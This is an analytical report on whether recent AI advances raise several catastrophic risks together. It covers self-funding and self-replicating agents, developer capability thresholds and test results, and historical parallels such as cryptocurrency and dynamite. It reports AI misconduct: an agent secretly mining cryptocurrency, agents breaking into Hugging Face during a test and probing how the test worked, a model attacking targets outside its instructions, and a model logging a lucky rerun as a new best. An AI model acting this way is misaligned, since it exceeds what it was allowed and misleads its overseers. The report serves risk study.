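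For an agent that can sell something regularly, dependable income is therefore a bigger obstacle than running costs. The blog posts earned about ten cents each. Ten copies of the agent probably couldn't earn ten times as much, because they would compete for the same readers and because platforms might remove mass-produced articles.

Replication requires a surplus. Suppose each new copy needs $168 to cover its first week. An agent with $32 left over each week could fund a copy about every five weeks, while one with $160 left could do so almost weekly. Qu and colleagues state the condition for survival as

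λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies start working and λ_takedown is the rate at which others shut copies down. If each copy creates another every five weeks but hosting companies find and remove it after three, the group will shrink. Faster detection can therefore stop the spread even if every copy is profitable.

Qu and colleagues reply to the objection that self-funding is too difficult by pointing out that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow activity, or only some of the time, and that costs are falling. This is a good reason not to rule out self-funding. They also argue that hosting companies and governments can make such agents rarer but can't prevent them, and that a few could still do great harm, as early malware and botnets (networks of hacked computers) did. But botnets ran on machines that their operators hadn't paid for, which suggests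 that an AI system with strong hacking skills might not need to fund itself.

Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. Marino and Juels mention that researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining uses computing power to earn coins, so the agent was diverting resources that its developers had paid for. Diverting computing power is much easier than finding customers, but it lasts only until the owner notices.

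### Resources and the four conditions

Money and computing power meet the first condition for a cross-domain jump, because projects in every hazard domain need them. The amounts needed differ greatly. A few hundred dollars might keep a small agent running or pay for some fraudulent messages, but advanced AI research can require far more computing power than a blog or vending business could fund.

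The ability to get resources without human help is rarely the main limit on these dangers. A criminal or weapons maker can pay for an AI system and open accounts for it, so misuse doesn't depend on the system earning money. An AI system acting outside human control does need to get its own resources, but in AISI's 2025 tests, models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at running copies of themselves and keeping access to machines. The main exception was passing identity checks. If agents learn to pass them, this will matter most for loss of control and for frauds that need many accounts.

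People have many substitutes for an AI's ability to obtain resources by itself, but an AI system without human support has fewer. A human sponsor can provide the money, accounts and computing power, stolen computers can replace rented ones, and *AutoVend* shows that a conventional program can run some businesses better than most agents. The sponsor need not intend harm. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release agents as experiments, and someone who did so might keep paying an agent's bills without knowing what it does.

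Agents' ability to obtain resources is improving quickly, and new payment tools could spread faster than banks and cloud companies adapt their checks. But these companies can limit several dangers without knowing which one they face. For example, a cloud company that requires a responsible person behind each account makes self-replication, some frauds and some intrusions harder. This protection is weakest against agents that use stolen accounts or hacked computers, because the agent then looks like a legitimate customer.

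## Have recent AI advances raised several dangers at once?

Recent AI models have raised some dangers at once, but not all of them. Their hacking skills improved the most, which makes them more useful to criminals and harder for their developers to contain. They also improved at biology and AI research, though OpenAI and Anthropic judged that the models compared below had not reached the companies' thresholds for new kinds of weapons or for automated AI research. There is too little information to say whether the models became more persuasive.

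### What the developers decided

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a High model can give novices meaningful help creating known severe threats. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human help. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal.

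Anthropic has one threshold for AI that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for AI that can help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Its threshold for AI research is met roughly when AI compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the model's hacking skill, although none of these thresholds required this.

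The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. "Precaution" means the developer applied safeguards without being sure the model had the ability. A dash marks a gap in the comparison and does not mean the model was found to be safe.

| Model | Hacking | Biology and chemistry | AI research | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
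| Claude Mythos Preview | Measured: a "step-change", with no formal level | Precaution for known weapons; judged below the new-weapons threshold after tests | Judged below threshold, mainly from daily use | Outside groups tested it |
| GPT-5.5 | Measured: above AISI's earlier trend | — | — | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | Reportedly weaker than the Mythos models | Safeguards for known weapons; below the new-weapons threshold | Below threshold | — |
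| GPT-6 Astra | Measured: Critical | Precaution: High; measured below Critical | Measured below High | Not among the three categories OpenAI classified |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | — | Below the new-weapons threshold | No sustained doubling of research speed | — |

OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for its models rose two levels in seven months. The company first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. In August, it said it could not rule out Critical for its next model, and in September it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating. The biology rating stayed at High. Ratings change in steps, so they can't show how fast the models improved, but other measurements also suggest that hacking ability grew unusually fast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above AISI's trend for cyber ability, while Epoch AI's index of general ability stayed close to its own trend.

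Anthropic treats hacking and biology as a joint problem when it releases models. According to the *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra restrictions in both fields.

Persuasion is harder to judge. Neither company's decisions in the table involve a persuasion threshold, though Anthropic considered the outside tests of Mythos Preview in its overall risk assessment. AISI published large experiments on conversational persuasion in December 2025, before any of these models came out. There is also little evidence on fraud. OpenAI found that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to requests for help with fraud, but this shows how willing the model is to help, not how much it could do. A jump in either ability might therefore have gone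 unnoticed.

### GPT-6 Astra improved more at hacking than at biological design

OpenAI, the security company Irregular and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows selected results from OpenAI's system card. Where OpenAI also tested a version of Astra without refusal training, the table gives the higher of the two scores.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
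|---|---|---|
| Breaking through software barriers | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Rebuilding biological AI models from published papers | 69% | 83% |
| Questions about human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Predicting how mutations change a protein's function | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble well for gene therapy | 0.529 | 0.528 |
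| Predicting interactions between viruses and host cells | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Success at finding and exploiting flaws in real products more than doubled. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems at odds with the Critical rating. OpenAI's evidence for that rating includes its own experiments, in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no technical advice. Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours, then took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release with all its protections. It had web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular tested it without the public internet, and these differences may explain part of the disagreement.

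The biology results vary by skill. Astra gained 14 percentage points at rebuilding biological AI models, which draws on reading papers, coding and fixing errors, although SecureBio used only six such tasks. Astra made almost no progress on questions about pathogens or on two of the three design-related predictions. A general advance in coding can therefore raise one part of biological risk without raising the rest. AISI also tested coding agents on this kind of rebuilding in October 2026, because it affects how well developers can protect a biological tool by restricting access.

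Refusals don't explain Astra's weak results on design, since OpenAI also tested a version without refusal training. But they do make scores on some of the easier biology tests harder to interpret, because OpenAI counts a refusal there as a correct answer to avoid underestimating what the model could do. On one set of questions about practical laboratory know-how, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in these adjusted scores to safety training rather than to greater ability in biology.

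In AI research, Astra found and fixed 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours to days. That is a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the level OpenAI uses as a sign of High capability.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its hacking skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that what worried Anthropic most in its own tests was the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those into a complete one. Combining them takes planning and persistence as well as security knowledge, so general skills would be expected to matter at this step.

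Anthropic's results show that several other dangerous abilities also improved, as we would expect if general training caused the jump. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known software flaws | 67% | 83% |
| Virology questions with images | 48% | 57% |
| Fatal errors in virus protocols by biologists using the model (out of 18) | 6.6 | 4.3 |
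| Key insights rediscovered in an unpublished AI research task | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

AI skills seem to have advanced broadly, reaching one danger level before the others. In the protocol trial, Anthropic would have considered a result notable if biologists averaged fewer than 1.8 fatal errors. The average fell by about a third, from 6.6 to 4.3, and two more drops of the same proportion would bring it to about 1.8. But progress has not been that regular. Biologists using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than with Opus 4.6, and each group had only 10 to 12 people.

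Anthropic also found that its models' general ability had started to rise faster. Using its own version of Epoch's index, based mostly on internal tests, it estimates that the pace increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on when the faster period is assumed to begin. The estimate is uncertain because few tests are hard enough for Mythos Preview. Still, hacking and general ability both seem to have accelerated in Anthropic's models, which weakens the idea that hacking jumped while general ability stayed on trend.

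Where Anthropic could identify what caused the faster pace, it credited advances by human researchers rather than AI. The researchers told the company that they had made these advances without significant AI help. Staff who used Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimates that this sped up overall progress by less than twofold, partly because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that doubling the pace through productivity alone would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

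### Separate abilities, different distances or targeted training?

Hacking could have reached a dangerous level first for any of three reasons. Hacking and biology may be separate abilities that improve at different rates. One general ability may be improving everywhere, but hacking becomes dangerous at a lower level of that ability than the other risks do. Or developers may be training their models more on the skills that hacking needs while avoiding dangerous biology.

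Mythos Preview's broad gains fit the idea of different distances best. Astra's results fit it less well, because a rise in general ability large enough to raise its hacking scores so much should also have improved its predictions in biology. But the biology tests may be insensitive, since even a much better model could gain little if the experimental data are noisy.

Results from rival models suggest that hacking is at least partly separate from other skills. According to R&D World, Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on a difficult software engineering test, 69.2 to 58.6, and on a broad test of expert knowledge, but GPT-5.5 leads 81.8 to 78.8 on a test of reproducing known software flaws. If a single general ability determined all three scores, we would expect the same model to lead on every test. The evidence is modest, though, because GPT-5.5's lead is small.

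Claude Opus 5 offers the clearest hint of targeted training. Anthropic considers it comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at AI research, but the blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that it is weaker at hacking and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. If so, developers have some control over which dangers rise with general ability. In related work on open models that work with proteins, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data was effective and selective, but that later training could undo the effect.

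An experiment could distinguish between the three explanations. A developer would make two copies of a model, train one on long coding jobs with no security content and the other on security tasks, and test both on hacking and biology with refusals removed. The two sets of tests would need a common scale, such as how hard each task is for an expert in the field.

| Explanation | Expected result |
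|---|---|
| Different distances | The coding copy gains about equally in hacking and biology |
| Separate abilities | The coding copy gains much more in hacking than in biology |
| Targeted training | Only the security copy gains much in hacking |

Even without such an experiment, the next few model releases could help show which explanation is right. If the distances to the thresholds differ, biology scores should keep rising with each release and eventually pass their thresholds without targeted training. If the abilities are separate, the design scores could stay flat through several more jumps in hacking scores. Targeted training is the hardest explanation for outsiders to test, because developers rarely publish what they trained their models on.

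### Hacking skill can raise misuse and loss of control together

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they were persistent, coordinated with one another and searched for information about how the test worked.

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra are now designed for both misuse, where a malicious user directs an attack, and loss of control, where the model starts one without permission. Better hacking skills make both more dangerous, but each needs different defences. Checking customers' identities can stop a criminal from using the model, but it can't stop an agent from breaking out during the developer's own tests. OpenAI therefore also encrypts stored copies of Astra and monitors all of the model's tool use inside the company.

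How likely a model is to misuse its skill is a separate question, and the evidence conflicts. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of its task. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But AISI found that in simulated cyberattacks, Astra attacked targets outside its instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be right, because a model could behave better in ordinary coding and worse when someone has already asked it to hack.

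Greater skill hasn't yet led to a comparable rise in harm. Epoch AI notes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch did not cause a catastrophe. This is a reason for less alarm, though it is stronger evidence about the first months after a release than about later ones. Defenders may also need longer to use what the models find. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software and that 99% still needed fixing, though it was not yet clear how many were genuine.

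Limits on access give defenders some time. AISI found in 2026 that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays this short, the hacking skill that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted in 2026 could be widely available in 2027.

### Poor judgement limits both weapons work and AI research

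Several dangers could rise together again if models gain a skill they still lack. Anthropic gave similar reasons for placing Mythos Preview below its new-weapons threshold and for doubting that it could replace researchers. In biology, experts found that the model preferred complicated plans to simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and developed users' bad ideas without questioning them. In the unpublished AI research task, it misjudged the quality of its ideas, tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions.

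For example, a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. After it finished improving the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments. Most of them reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, and the model recorded one such result as a new best. A researcher who worked this way would waste computing power and believe in progress that hadn't happened, and someone developing a weapon would waste materials and months of work.

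A model's lack of good judgement may therefore limit both dangers, at least when the people using it lack that judgement too. Anthropic found that experts could already construct largely feasible catastrophic scenarios, so a model with better judgement would help them less than it would help a team that can't tell a workable plan from a hopeless one. That team would still need materials and laboratory skill.

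Several Anthropic employees have been working for months to fix these weaknesses, because the same weaknesses make the model worse at ordinary work. A training method that fixed them could make the model better at both AI research and weapons planning, even if the training included no biology.

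## Did earlier general-purpose technologies open several kinds of harm at once?

Some earlier technologies led to several kinds of crime and violence, but these usually arrived years apart. Cryptocurrency is the closest parallel to a shared bottleneck, because it solved the problem of getting paid from a distance, which had held back both drug dealers and extortionists. Online drug markets appeared about two years after Bitcoin, and ransomware that demanded bitcoin spread widely after nearly five. The harms from dynamite and the car took longer to develop.

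### What makes a technology general-purpose?

In *General Purpose Technologies*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) define these technologies as ones that many industries use, that keep improving, and whose improvements make it more worthwhile for those industries to innovate too. Electric motors, for example, first saved factories money on power. Factories gained more when owners rearranged their machines, which no longer had to stand near the belts and shafts of a steam engine. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity in US manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930.

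Cryptocurrency and dynamite are narrower than electricity, so they fit the definition of a general-purpose technology only loosely. But criminals, like factory owners, need time to reorganise their work around a new technology, which is one reason harms can appear later than the technology itself.

### Cryptocurrency and payment from a distance

Cryptocurrency lets criminals receive payment from a distance without going through a bank. Every earlier way of paying a criminal had a drawback. Cash is hard to trace, but someone has to collect it. A bank transfer works from a distance, but the bank knows the account holder and may be able to reverse the payment.

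Ransomware, software that blocks access to a victim's files or computer until they pay, shows the difference this made. WGBH's *The Strange History of Ransomware* (2017) describes the first case, the AIDS Trojan of 1989. Joseph Popp, an American biologist, posted health researchers 20,000 floppy disks disguised as a survey about the risk of AIDS. After a number of restarts, the program locked the computer and demanded $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Few victims paid, according to Bournemouth University's *A history of ransomware*.

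Even with an easy way to pay, nobody would have needed to, because the program scrambled only the names of files and victims could recover the key from its code, as History of Information's *Dr. Joseph Popp Writes the AIDS Trojan Horse* explains.

Criminals solved the encryption problem first. According to a timeline by the software company Ivanti, the idea of using public-key encryption for extortion dates to the mid-1990s, and ransomware that used it appeared in 2005. With this method, the key that locks the files can't unlock them, so victims can't recover their files by examining the program. Yet most ransomware before 2013 was a bluff that locked the screen without encrypting anything, according to eWeek's *CryptoLocker Ransomware Likely Grabbed Millions*. This eight-year gap fits the idea that payment was the remaining obstacle, though criminals may also have kept bluffing because it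 was simpler.

CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, combined strong encryption with remote payment. Victims had 72 hours to pay in bitcoin or by MoneyPak, a prepaid voucher. SPAMfighter's *CryptoLocker Ransomware Has Infected around 250,000 Computers* cites the security company Dell SecureWorks, which estimated that the program infected 200,000 to 250,000 computers in about four months and that at least 0.4% of victims paid, typically about $300. At that minimum rate, payments would total $240,000 to $300,000, though other estimates ran into the millions. SonicWall's *Cryptowall Ransomware uses Bitcoin and TOR exclusively* (2014) reports that by June 2014 a successor, CryptoWall, accepted only bitcoin and hid its servers using Tor, a network that conceals users' locations.

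MoneyPak could replace cryptocurrency only for small ransoms. Orrick's *FinCEN reports ransomware payments exceeded $2.1B from 2022 to 2024* (2025) summarises data from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, on 4,194 incidents from 2022 to 2024. The average payment per incident was about $500,000, which would take nearly 1,700 MoneyPak vouchers of $300. Cryptocurrency therefore mattered more for the growth of ransomware than for its start. Reported payments averaged about $270 million a year from 2013 to 2021 and $700 million a year from 2022 to 2024, although better reporting may explain part of the increase.

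Bromium Labs' *Understanding Crypto-Ransomware* points out that online drug markets used the same combination of Tor and bitcoin. Silk Road, the first large one, opened in 2011, and the FBI closed it in October 2013, a month after CryptoLocker appeared. Drug dealers could start earlier because they already had a product, could deliver it by post, and didn't need malicious software.

Large-scale use of cryptocurrency for other crimes came later. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) puts illicit flows at a record $158 billion in 2025, up nearly 145% in a year. Chainalysis, another company that tracks these payments, has a similar estimate and attributes much of the growth to countries avoiding sanctions. Payments to sanctioned entities rose by 694%, according to The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain*. Transparency International U.S.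 (2026) cautions that such private estimates show only the general direction.

A country that wants to move billions needs a much larger market than a drug dealer does, which probably explains some of this delay. Criminals also need ways to launder what they receive. Chainalysis found that Chinese-language laundering networks grew from a handful of active cryptocurrency wallets to nearly 1,800 within a few years (Bloomberg Government, *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime*, 2026).

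Authorities responded slowly. FinCEN's list of actions against ransomware includes a 2016 warning to banks and a 2017 penalty against BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange. Police disrupted two major ransomware groups in December 2023 and February 2024. PYMNTS reports that ransomware payments then fell from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, though the number of incidents fell only from 1,512 to 1,476.

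Chainalysis's separate figures show ransomware payments falling another 8% in 2025 while claimed attacks rose by about 50%, according to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. Criminals earned about 39% less per claimed attack. Payments have also become easier to block in one respect, because issuers can freeze stablecoins, which now account for 63% of illicit transactions according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025).

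### Dynamite

Before dynamite, a bomber could use gunpowder, which was weaker, or nitroglycerin, which could easily kill the person carrying it. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer explosive for industry. Almost anyone could buy it, and in Oregon it cost 36 cents a pound, according to *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020). Cronin's book *Power to the People*, discussed in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), describes how competitors produced as many as 125 varieties. Governments were reluctant to restrict an explosive that mines and railways relied on.

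Prominent political bombings began about twelve years after the patent. The Russian group People's Will bombed one of Tsar Alexander II's trains in 1879 and assassinated him in 1881. Irish republicans known as Fenians ran a bombing campaign in Britain from 1881 to 1885. Anarchist attacks followed in many countries. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) reports that anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings in the United States between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. Ordinary criminals used dynamite too. In the early twentieth century, extortionists known as the Black Hand bombed the homes and shops of people in American cities who refused to pay.

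Bombers also needed a motive and an audience. Cronin argues that telegraph cables and cheap newspapers made the attacks famous around the world, while anarchist pamphlets encouraged more of them. But political terror didn't depend on dynamite. Law notes that the Ku Klux Klan and its allies carried out the century's largest terrorist campaign after the American Civil War, and they relied mainly on older weapons.

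Britain passed a strict explosives law in 1883, two years into the Fenian campaign. According to Hammes, regulation reduced bombings in Europe, but bombings continued in the United States, which failed to regulate explosives, until the country dealt with the social causes. The comparison is only suggestive, because Europe and the United States differed in many other ways.

### The motor car

Cars gave criminals a fast way to escape. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, and the first recorded car theft came ten years later, when a mechanic in Paris stole a baron's Peugeot (Butcher, 2019). Theft became a major problem only once many people owned cars. By 1918 thieves were stealing more than 27,000 cars a year in 28 large American cities, according to an FBI history quoted in Now I Know's *How to Sell a Stolen Plane*. The FBI also says cars made it easier to rob banks, kidnap people and transport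 stolen goods. The Bonnot gang, which robbed a Paris bank messenger in 1911, is often credited with the first getaway by car.

Cars were especially useful to criminals because police powers ended at state borders. The National Auto Auction Association describes how thieves near a border could take a stolen car out of the local police's jurisdiction. States that did not require owners to register their cars became "dumping grounds" for stolen ones, according to Automobile and American Life (2014).

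The *National Motor Vehicle Theft Act* (1919) made it a federal crime to take a stolen car across state lines. TIME's *Undoing Dyer* reports 2,123 convictions under the act in 1929 and says that a third of the Justice Department's secret operatives were soon working only on catching car thieves.

Car bombs became a regular weapon of insurgents later still, after the Second World War and about sixty years after Benz's patent. This kind of attack didn't strictly require a car, since the bomb that killed 30 people on Wall Street in 1920 was in a horse-drawn wagon.

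### Printed guns and the problem of choosing cases

People have feared 3D-printed guns since 2013, when an American activist published the design of the first well-known one. In principle, they remove an obstacle shared by many kinds of violent criminals, since anyone with a printer could make an untraceable weapon. But the harm has so far been small. Michigan Public (2025) cites data from the campaign group Everytown showing that police in 20 US cities recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, still a small share of all the guns they recovered.

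One likely reason is that an American criminal can usually get a conventional gun more easily than they can make one. Australia is a better test because guns are harder to get there. Even so, organised criminals have yet to fully adopt printed guns, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Availability and purchase of digital firearms products among online Australians* (2026). It also cites a study of more than 200 incidents over ten years in which police recovered printed guns. Most involved making, selling or possessing the guns, not firing them.

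The tenfold rise since 2020 means that the conclusion about printed guns could still change. They looked like a false alarm seven years after the first design, but four years later they looked like a small, rapidly growing problem.

Cryptocurrency, dynamite and the car, by contrast, are famous examples because harm followed. Suppose 100 new technologies alarm the police and five of them lead to several kinds of crime. A historian who studies only those five will find several harms every time, although the true rate is 5%. In her reply to the reviews, Cronin says her book isn't "a randomized examination of all lethal technologies". She did examine explosives that didn't spread as dynamite did, such as guncotton and gelignite, and the comparison helps explain dynamite's popularity. But estimating how often a new technology leads to several harms would require a list of technologies made before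 anyone knew the results.

### How far apart did the harms arrive?

The table gives approximate delays, in years after the technology first appeared.

| Technology | First prominent harm | Later harms | Early major response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency (2009) | Online drug markets: 2 | Ransomware paid in bitcoin: 5; surge in sanctions evasion: 16 | US penalty against an exchange: 8 |
| Dynamite (1867) | Political bombings: 12 | Bombings for extortion: about 40 | British explosives law: 16 |
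| Motor car (1886) | Theft: 10 | Getaway robbery: 25; regular use of car bombs: about 60 | US federal theft law: 33 |

Harms of the same kind could arrive together. The Russian and Irish bombings began within about two years of each other. Different kinds of harm arrived between about three years and several decades apart, because each still needed something else, such as strong encryption for ransomware or widespread car ownership for large-scale theft.

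Even so, several harms sometimes arrived before defences adapted, as in a cross-domain jump. Drug markets and ransomware appeared before the 2017 penalty against BTC-e, and car theft and getaway robbery came before the 1919 federal law. A gap of years between harms gives little protection if governments take even longer to respond. However, these cases don't show several dangers rising within months, and the delays are approximate because first uses are often poorly recorded.

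### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI spreads much faster than physical goods. Dynamite spread as companies built factories to make it. Hammes reports Cronin's finding that the vast majority of 1,291 bombings happened within 150 miles of a dynamite factory. An AI company can give millions of people a new model on the day it is released. Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026) warn in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that once a new technology is released, it may be too late to shape how people use it.

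Nobel couldn't see who was using his dynamite or take it back, but a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts. It can't do this with open models that people run themselves.

AI may also shorten the delays by supplying some of the missing requirements. Extortionists took years to combine strong encryption with a good way to get paid, and an AI system that can write software and find information could help criminals combine such tools sooner. It would have less effect on delays caused by building factories, recruiting accomplices or waiting for a market to grow.

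Finally, dynamite and cars do deliberate harm only when a person uses them, so their history is evidence about misuse and not about loss of control. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, and an agent can hold cryptocurrency in its own wallet. Some of the historical delays probably occurred because people needed time to think of a harmful use and learn from one another's attempts. An AI system acting by itself might need much less time.

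## Why might general AI skills not be what holds catastrophe back?

For most people who might misuse AI, a lack of general skills is probably not the main obstacle. People can already plan for months, use computers, hold bank accounts and hire others. A lack of motive, materials, practical skill or a safe way to collect money more often stops them. This argument is strongest for biological weapons, ordinary cybercrime and states. It is weaker for attacks meant to spy or destroy, and most of it doesn't apply to an AI system acting without human help.

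### People already have these skills

A fraud gang needs to plan ahead, use websites, correct mistakes and open accounts, but it doesn't need an AI agent with these skills if it can recruit people who have them and rent expertise. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how cybercrime has become a service industry since the 2000s. Some groups specialise in breaking into computers, others rent out networks of hacked machines, and poorly paid workers with almost no technical skill run some of the tools.

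AI could still change the price. Suppose it can do a share *s* of the work in a crime, measured by cost, and does that work *k* times more cheaply. With the same budget, a criminal can then afford

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times as many attempts. If AI does 80% of the work at a tenth of the cost, the criminal can afford about 3.6 times as many.

*How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) describes two cases that suggest AI is already increasing the scale of cyberattacks. In one, an attacker used AI models to compromise about 400 million records from nine Mexican government agencies, simply by giving the models tasks and leaving them to work out the steps. In the other, a Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations with a lead agent that divided the work among other agents. They found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment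 in a month. Skilled hackers might have managed the same without AI, and neither account shows how many people or hours the AI replaced.

The argument also doesn't cover loss of control, where no person supplies the skills that an AI system lacks.

### Few people want to cause mass harm

Most terrorists use simple weapons. Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of recorded attacks in the last decade, according to Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), a news article about a study by Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian. Terrorist groups are short of time and money, and testing new methods exposes them to surveillance and infiltration. In the study, CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Homeland Security Newswire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change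 Terrorist Threats?* also finds little evidence that generative AI has significantly improved what terrorists can do.

A preference for simple weapons doesn't prove modest aims, however. Groups may choose guns because guns work, and they might choose differently if AI made a more destructive weapon reliable. A shortage of would-be attackers also doesn't cancel the effect of better means. Expected harm is

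number of attempts × chance of success × average severity,

and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses these three quantities to assess catastrophic terrorism. If only a handful of people ever try, a tenfold rise in their chance of success still multiplies the expected harm by ten.

Righetti (2025) estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that, under his assumptions about AI assistance, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. At constant rates, that means going from about one epidemic every 670 years to one every 100 years. The number of attempts could also grow, since expecting to fail may be all that stops some people with the motive today.

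Groups that already kill people can also use AI to do so more effectively. A researcher interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, for Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. They described using leading AI models since 2023 to study failed attacks, improve weapons and tactics, and avoid detection. None of these uses had led to the kind of mass-casualty attack that AI safety experts warn about, and interviews can't show which attacks would have failed without AI. But the members used AI to learn from failure and find knowledge, which are general skills. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

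### Materials and practical knowledge

A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and no AI skill can replace either. For biological weapons, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that knowledge is a greater obstacle than materials. According to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she thinks new tools, including AI, don't remove this obstacle because they require new expertise.

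The best example in Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff couldn't produce it until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, conditions and knowledge then took three more years, and production took five years in all. The staff also had money, materials and state support, so a shortage of general skills doesn't explain the delay.

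Ouagrham-Gormley holds that tacit knowledge, or practical know-how, exists in several places. Individuals have skills they may not know they are using, teams know things that no single member does, and an organisation's habits affect how well people learn from one another. Secret programmes learn more slowly because they organise their work to avoid detection, and even the threat of discovery can disrupt them. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and Japan, the prospect of an inspection or police activity could lead weapons makers to stop work, move equipment and possibly destroy documents and stocks.

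Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The gas killed more than a dozen people, but the cult's earlier attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths. Aum had money, trained scientists and members who could run businesses and buy equipment, and it wanted to kill on a large scale. A lack of general skills or motive does not seem to have been its main limit.

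After the Tokyo attack, Western governments worried a great deal about similar ones. The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) argues that such an attack is so complex that security services should notice the preparations. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* says that, despite official fears, terrorists produced only crude chemical and biological weapons of low lethality after 2001. The article still concludes that AI and synthetic biology will probably change this, partly because the warnings now come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. That is a weak reason, since AI companies also have an interest in giving such warnings. Hughes and colleagues argue that dramatic warnings make the technology look powerful and help attract investment.

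People who think AI erodes the barrier point to its ability to explain why an experiment has failed. Both sides cite RAND, a US think tank. Lee cites its 2025 finding that turning AI's knowledge into a weapon would still require expertise and laboratory work. George Mason University's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats* cites reports by RAND and another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, that AI can compensate for missing knowledge by troubleshooting. Both claims can be true, because a person may need less expertise than before and still need some.

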